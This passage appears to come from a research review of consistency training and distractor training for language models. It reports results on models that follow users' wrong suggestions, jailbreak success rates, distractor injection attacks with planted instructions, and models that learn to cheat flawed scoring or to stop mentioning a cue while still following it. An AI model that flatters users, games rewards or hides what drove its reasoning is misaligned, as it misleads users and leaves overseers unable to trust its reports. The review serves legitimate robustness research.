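where *h*ₗₜ is the list of activations at layer *l* and token *t*. The clean activations come from the original model and stay fixed. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because matching every token made training unstable.

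Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind first checked that this could help by copying clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small model. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying. Copying at only one layer gave 65%, so other layers carry much of the suggestion's influence.

They then trained five models on questions where the user preferred a wrong answer and tested them on MMLU questions, which weren't used in training.

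| Model | Chose the suggested wrong answer: before / output / activation | Accuracy without suggestions: before / output / activation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% / 38.3% / 36.0% | 61.0% / 61.6% / 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6% / 20.0% / 17.6% | 76.9% / 78.7% / 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9% / 26.0% / 26.7% | 65.9% / 66.0% / 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2% / 20.5% / 19.9% | 81.4% / 82.3% / 83.3% |
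| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% / 10.8% / 13.3% | 90.3% / 89.1% / 87.8% |

The gains carried over to new questions, and within the Gemma 3 family they were as large for the 27-billion-parameter model as for the 4-billion-parameter one. Gemini had less room to improve. If its errors on the clean questions were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would have chosen the suggested one about 3% of the time even without the suggestion. The activation version's gain on Gemini is small enough to be chance, but its loss of 2.5 points on clean questions probably isn't. All the Gemini runs had thinking turned off, so we can't tell from them whether consistency training helps a model that reasons first.

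It matters that the training answers come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it followed the suggestions more often. They also tried preference training, which makes a model more likely to give a preferred response, here the one to the clean prompt, and less likely to give a rejected one. This was the most effective method on Gemma 2 2B, but it nearly doubled the rate at which Gemini chose the suggested answer, to 27.0%.

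### Ignoring too much

In this training, the user's preferred answer was always wrong, so a model could do well by ignoring anything a user adds or by avoiding whichever option the user names. Either habit would cause errors when the user is right. If the user in the printing problem adds that head office prints the first 400 pages free, which makes Plan B cheaper, a model that has learned to repeat its clean answer would still choose Plan A.

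Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model might ignore too much and that their tests for this were not exhaustive. Their closest evidence comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. The output version cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 98.1% to 73.1% on one test and from 89.5% to 77.9% on another. Each of these two tests has only about 100 prompts, and the researchers had selected a training run that favoured safety. They expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training would reduce these refusals.

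A similar remedy could work for irrelevant material. Developers could mix useful corrections in with the useless remarks and train the model to change its answer only for the corrections. They would then need to test the model on both, because a model that rarely follows wrong suggestions may also ignore correct ones.

### Reinforcing a fault in the clean answer

Consistency training also depends on the clean answer being worth copying. If a model gets the printing problem wrong without a cue, the training teaches it to give the same wrong answer when the cue is present. Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts that the model already handled safely, to avoid making it consistently unsafe.

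In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested consistency training on models that already had a fault. They first trained open-weight models on arithmetic conversations in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. Many of the resulting models also confirmed wrong answers. Consistency training increased how often they did so by an average of 18.8 percentage points with the activation version and 10.0 points with the output version. The activation version reduced the rate in only 2 of 20 runs. The output version reduced it in 7 of 20, which suggests harm but could be due to chance.

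Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Google DeepMind's results to their own models being sycophantic at the start, so that the clean responses were often sycophantic too. This is plausible, but their sample training pair doesn't show it clearly, because the clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and gives the model no opinion to agree with. The sycophancy may have appeared in other ways, since they describe the sycophantic responses as following a fixed pattern of validation and praise.

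The harm also depended on earlier training. On average across the methods tested, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the Llama 3.1 base models, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the versions that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Most people use instruction-trained models, so the risk may be greatest for developers who apply consistency training early.

Consistency training also reduced cheating in models trained to exploit flaws in how a task is scored, by 55.2 points with the activation version and 48.5 with the output version. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behaviour that varies between prompts and strengthens behaviour that is stable. They recommend correcting sycophancy before the training and testing for harmful behaviour again afterwards.

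### Hiding the influence of a cue

The output version trains a model to copy the entire clean response, which doesn't mention the cue. The model may learn to stop mentioning the user's suggestion while still following it, and someone reading its reasoning would then miss the cause of the error.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, proposed matching only how often the model chooses the suggested option. They sample many responses to the same question with and without the cue, then reward each response to the cued prompt by

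reward = −(*p* − *p*₀)(*t* − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of cued responses that choose the suggested option, *p*₀ is the share of clean responses that choose it, and *t* is 1 if the response being scored chose it and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a model picks Plan B in 40% of runs when the user suggests it and in 5% of runs otherwise. A response that picks Plan B gets −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that picks Plan A gets −0.35 × −0.40 = +0.14. As the two rates approach each other, the rewards shrink to zero. The reward depends only on the final choice, so writing that the user suggested Plan B doesn't lower it.

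Researchers compared rate matching with the output version on Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. With each method, they trained the models on one cue, an argument for a wrong option that the user said they had read somewhere. They then tested the models with that cue and five new ones on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The new cues included an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, a black square beside it, and an earlier turn in which the model appeared to have chosen it.

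| Result | Output version | Rate matching |
|---|---|---|
| Following the training cue | Fell more | Fell less |
| Following new cues, Llama | Fell | Fell by about as much |
| Following new cues, gpt-oss | No clear change | Fell |
| Mentioning new cues, Llama | Fell substantially | No significant fall |
| Mentioning new cues, gpt-oss | Fell substantially | Rose |

The output version failed to carry over in gpt-oss mainly because the model became more likely to defend the wrong answer from the earlier turn. All the training prompts had a single turn.

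Mentions could have fallen even if the models weren't concealing anything. Imran and colleagues counted mentions only on questions where the answer switched to the suggested option, and they ran each prompt once. A guessing model that picks an option 20% of the time, with or without a cue, will appear to switch to it on 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of questions. Guessing was probably common, since the two models answered only 13% and 11% of the clean questions correctly before training. As training weakens a cue's effect, a larger share of the switches happen by chance, and in those cases there is no influence for the model to disclose.

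This can't easily explain the results on the new cues. In gpt-oss, mentions fell with the output version, but switching stayed about as common as before. In Llama, the two methods reduced switching by similar amounts, but only the output version substantially reduced mentions. Training on pairs of identical clean prompts left mentions close to their original level, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the drop. Concealment is therefore the most likely explanation, at least for these two models.

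Rate matching doesn't guarantee openness. In gpt-oss, it significantly reduced mentions of the cue used in training, although chance switches may explain some of the drop. Imran and colleagues also warn that rewarding only the final answer can still change the reasoning indirectly. Rate matching used only 64 questions, but with two prompts per question and 128 responses per prompt, it needed 16,384 responses. The output version used 2,048 cued examples and 2,048 ordinary instructions. Neither method clearly changed accuracy on the clean questions.

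### Where in the network to enforce consistency

The activation version matches the running total of information that passes from layer to layer. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, 2026) also tried matching two components that feed into this total: how each attention head divides its attention, and the activity inside the MLP blocks, which process each token separately.

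Averaged over five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, both variants reduced sycophancy more than the output version did. Attention matching scored 0.019 on held-out prompts and MLP matching scored 0.19, on a scale where the untrained model scores 1 and lower scores mean less bias. The original activation version did best on MMLU questions with suggested answers.

Attention matching fits the earlier evidence that irrelevant text can draw attention away from the question. But the three internal methods changed the model in much the same way. In the small Gemma 3 4B, copying one activation from the middle of a trained model into the untrained one recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions where training had corrected a wrong suggested answer. The output version changed the same stream of information in a different direction, and combining methods didn't help.

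Whether it is better to enforce consistency inside the model or in its outputs depends on the problem. Internal matching worked well when the experimenters could add and remove a cue around a fixed question, but failed when the unwanted behaviour developed over a long conversation. In Gemma 3 27B, all three internal methods increased the distressed language the model produced after repeated rejections, while the output method nearly eliminated it.

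Gautam and colleagues also checked whether training against one problem helped with others. The output version, trained only on jailbreaks, reduced Gemma's sycophancy score from 1.00 to 0.42. But in the same comparison, the success rate of jailbreaks went from 49% to 51%, so it is unclear what the model had learned. Training the model to stay calm after rejections raised the jailbreak success rate to 87%, possibly because the model learned to keep engaging under pressure. None of the methods worked on a sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic, which is a reason to doubt that success with multiple-choice suggestions extends to sycophancy in general.

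They report that general ability stayed within 0.02% of the original on samples from two benchmarks. On a sample of fewer than 5,000 questions, 0.02% is less than one answer, so the figure may mean 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or two percentage points.

### Practice on problems with distractors

Another approach is to train on problems that contain irrelevant material, with correct solutions as the target. Yang and colleagues did this with GSM-DC, a set of arithmetic problems that a computer builds in four steps:

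1. Create a network of quantities, some of which depend on others.
2. Choose a path through the network that leads to the answer.
3. Attach extra quantities that may depend on the path but that the path never needs.
4. Turn every link into a sentence and shuffle the sentences.

In a simple example, Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, and Science Park has one more Zion market than Arts Campus has T&T supermarkets. Engineering Campus has equal numbers of Zion markets and T&T supermarkets. The question is how many Zion markets Science Park has. The answer is 4, and the sentence about Engineering Campus is the distractor. Because the computer has the path to the answer, it can check every step of a solution as well as the result.

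Yang and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.2 1B on 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps. For a two-step problem, "light" means up to two distractors and "hard" means five or more. The table shows the share of problems on which a model got every step right.

| Training problems | Up to 15 steps, clean | Up to 15 steps, distractors | 16 to 22 steps, clean | 16 to 22 steps, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
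| Clean | 82.0% | 35.9% | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| Light distractors | 67.3% | 64.8% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Medium distractors | 69.4% | 65.8% | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Hard distractors | 82.3% | 78.0% | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Mixed distractors | 78.1% | 73.2% | 15.6% | 15.3% |

Training with hard distractors gave the best results in every column. On problems of familiar length, it reduced the loss caused by distractors from 46 points to 4 without hurting performance on clean problems. This is also some evidence against the worry that such training makes models ignore too much. In GSM-DC, needed sentences look just like distractors, so a model that dropped sentences by their appearance would fail.

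Training on weaker distractors improved accuracy on problems of familiar length that contained distractors, but lowered it on problems without distractors and on all longer problems. This result is harder to explain, but it shows that exposure to irrelevant material isn't enough to produce a general improvement. The hard problems may have helped partly by giving the model more practice at following a large network.

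The longer problems differ from the training problems in length but not in the kind of distractor. They also leave less room for distractors, because the network has a fixed maximum size. That may be why the copy trained on hard distractors did almost as badly on long clean problems as on long problems with distractors. A search method raised accuracy on the long problems with distractors from 18.6% to 24.2% by generating several possible next steps and using a second trained model to choose among them. It needs more computation, and some of the gain may come simply from trying several steps. Yang and colleagues trained only a one-billion-parameter model, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

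### Training against distracting tasks

A prompt can also contain a whole unrelated task, such as a logic puzzle with a hidden instruction to solve it first. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a set of such prompts and trained reasoning models on them, first with examples of good responses and then with pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They report gains of more than 50 points on challenging attacks.

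Some of the untrained models scored below 20% under attack, which left room for a gain that large. The attacks also included instructions that conflicted with the user's task. A model could resist these by learning to disregard planted instructions, but that skill wouldn't help it ignore the price of a printer, because the price doesn't instruct it to do anything.

### Rewarding the use of relevant information

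NoisyBench, the benchmark Lee and colleagues used for their prompting tests, has a wider range of tasks. Its eleven datasets cover document search, reasoning, tool use, and questions about a model's values or biases. The clean version and the three versions with distractors each have 2,766 examples. The researchers removed 2.7% of the original examples while checking that no distractor helped with the answer.

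The "up to 80%" drop in the abstract comes from one small model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average score fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with close distractors. That average is a harmonic mean, which enlarges the drop because one tool-use score fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. The ordinary average of the same eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or by 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reported drop is 38%, while the ordinary average falls by 29%.

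Lee and colleagues also argue that random text is enough to make a model misaligned, but the result they cite, Gemini's fall from 94.0% to 60.5% on a test of social bias, comes from close distractors. Gemini scored 90.0% with random documents and 84.0% with unrelated chat.

To improve robustness, researchers built a training set of questions with added hints, distractors or both. They used it for ordinary fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and learns from a reward. One reward depended only on the final answer. The other, called the Rationale-Aware Reward, also gave credit when the reasoning identified the helpful information.

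Extra credit for using the right information might help in the printing problem. A model that adds the printer's £180 to both bills still concludes that Plan A is cheaper, so a reward for the final answer would reinforce the mistake. The extra credit would favour a solution that uses only the page count and the two price lists.

| Model and added material | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reward for answer only | Reward for answer and useful information |
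|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random documents | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, unrelated chat | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, close distractor | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random documents | 11.6 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, unrelated chat | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |

The reward for useful information did best in all five rows, where changing the prompt had helped little or not at all. But the most impressive number, 55.5, seems to be a mistake. The harmonic mean of the eleven scores published for that row is 44.7, which makes the gain over the untrained model 25% instead of 55%. Most of the remaining advantage over the answer-only reward comes from one reasoning test, where the score doubled. In the other rows, the extra reward added 1.6 to 4.9 points.

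The training and test sets came from different sources but contained the same three kinds of distractor, so the results show that the gains carry over to new examples, but not whether they carry over to new kinds of distractor. Both models are small, and all the scores come from prompts with distractors, so they don't show whether training made the models worse at problems without them.

Fine-tuning lowered the average in every row, although it had worked well on GSM-DC. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. GSM-DC couldn't have revealed this, because it tested the model only on the kind of problem it had just been trained on. The source of the training answers may also matter. The NoisyBench training set was based on an existing Nvidia dataset, and Gemini's accuracy had also fallen sharply when it was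 trained on another model's answers instead of its own.
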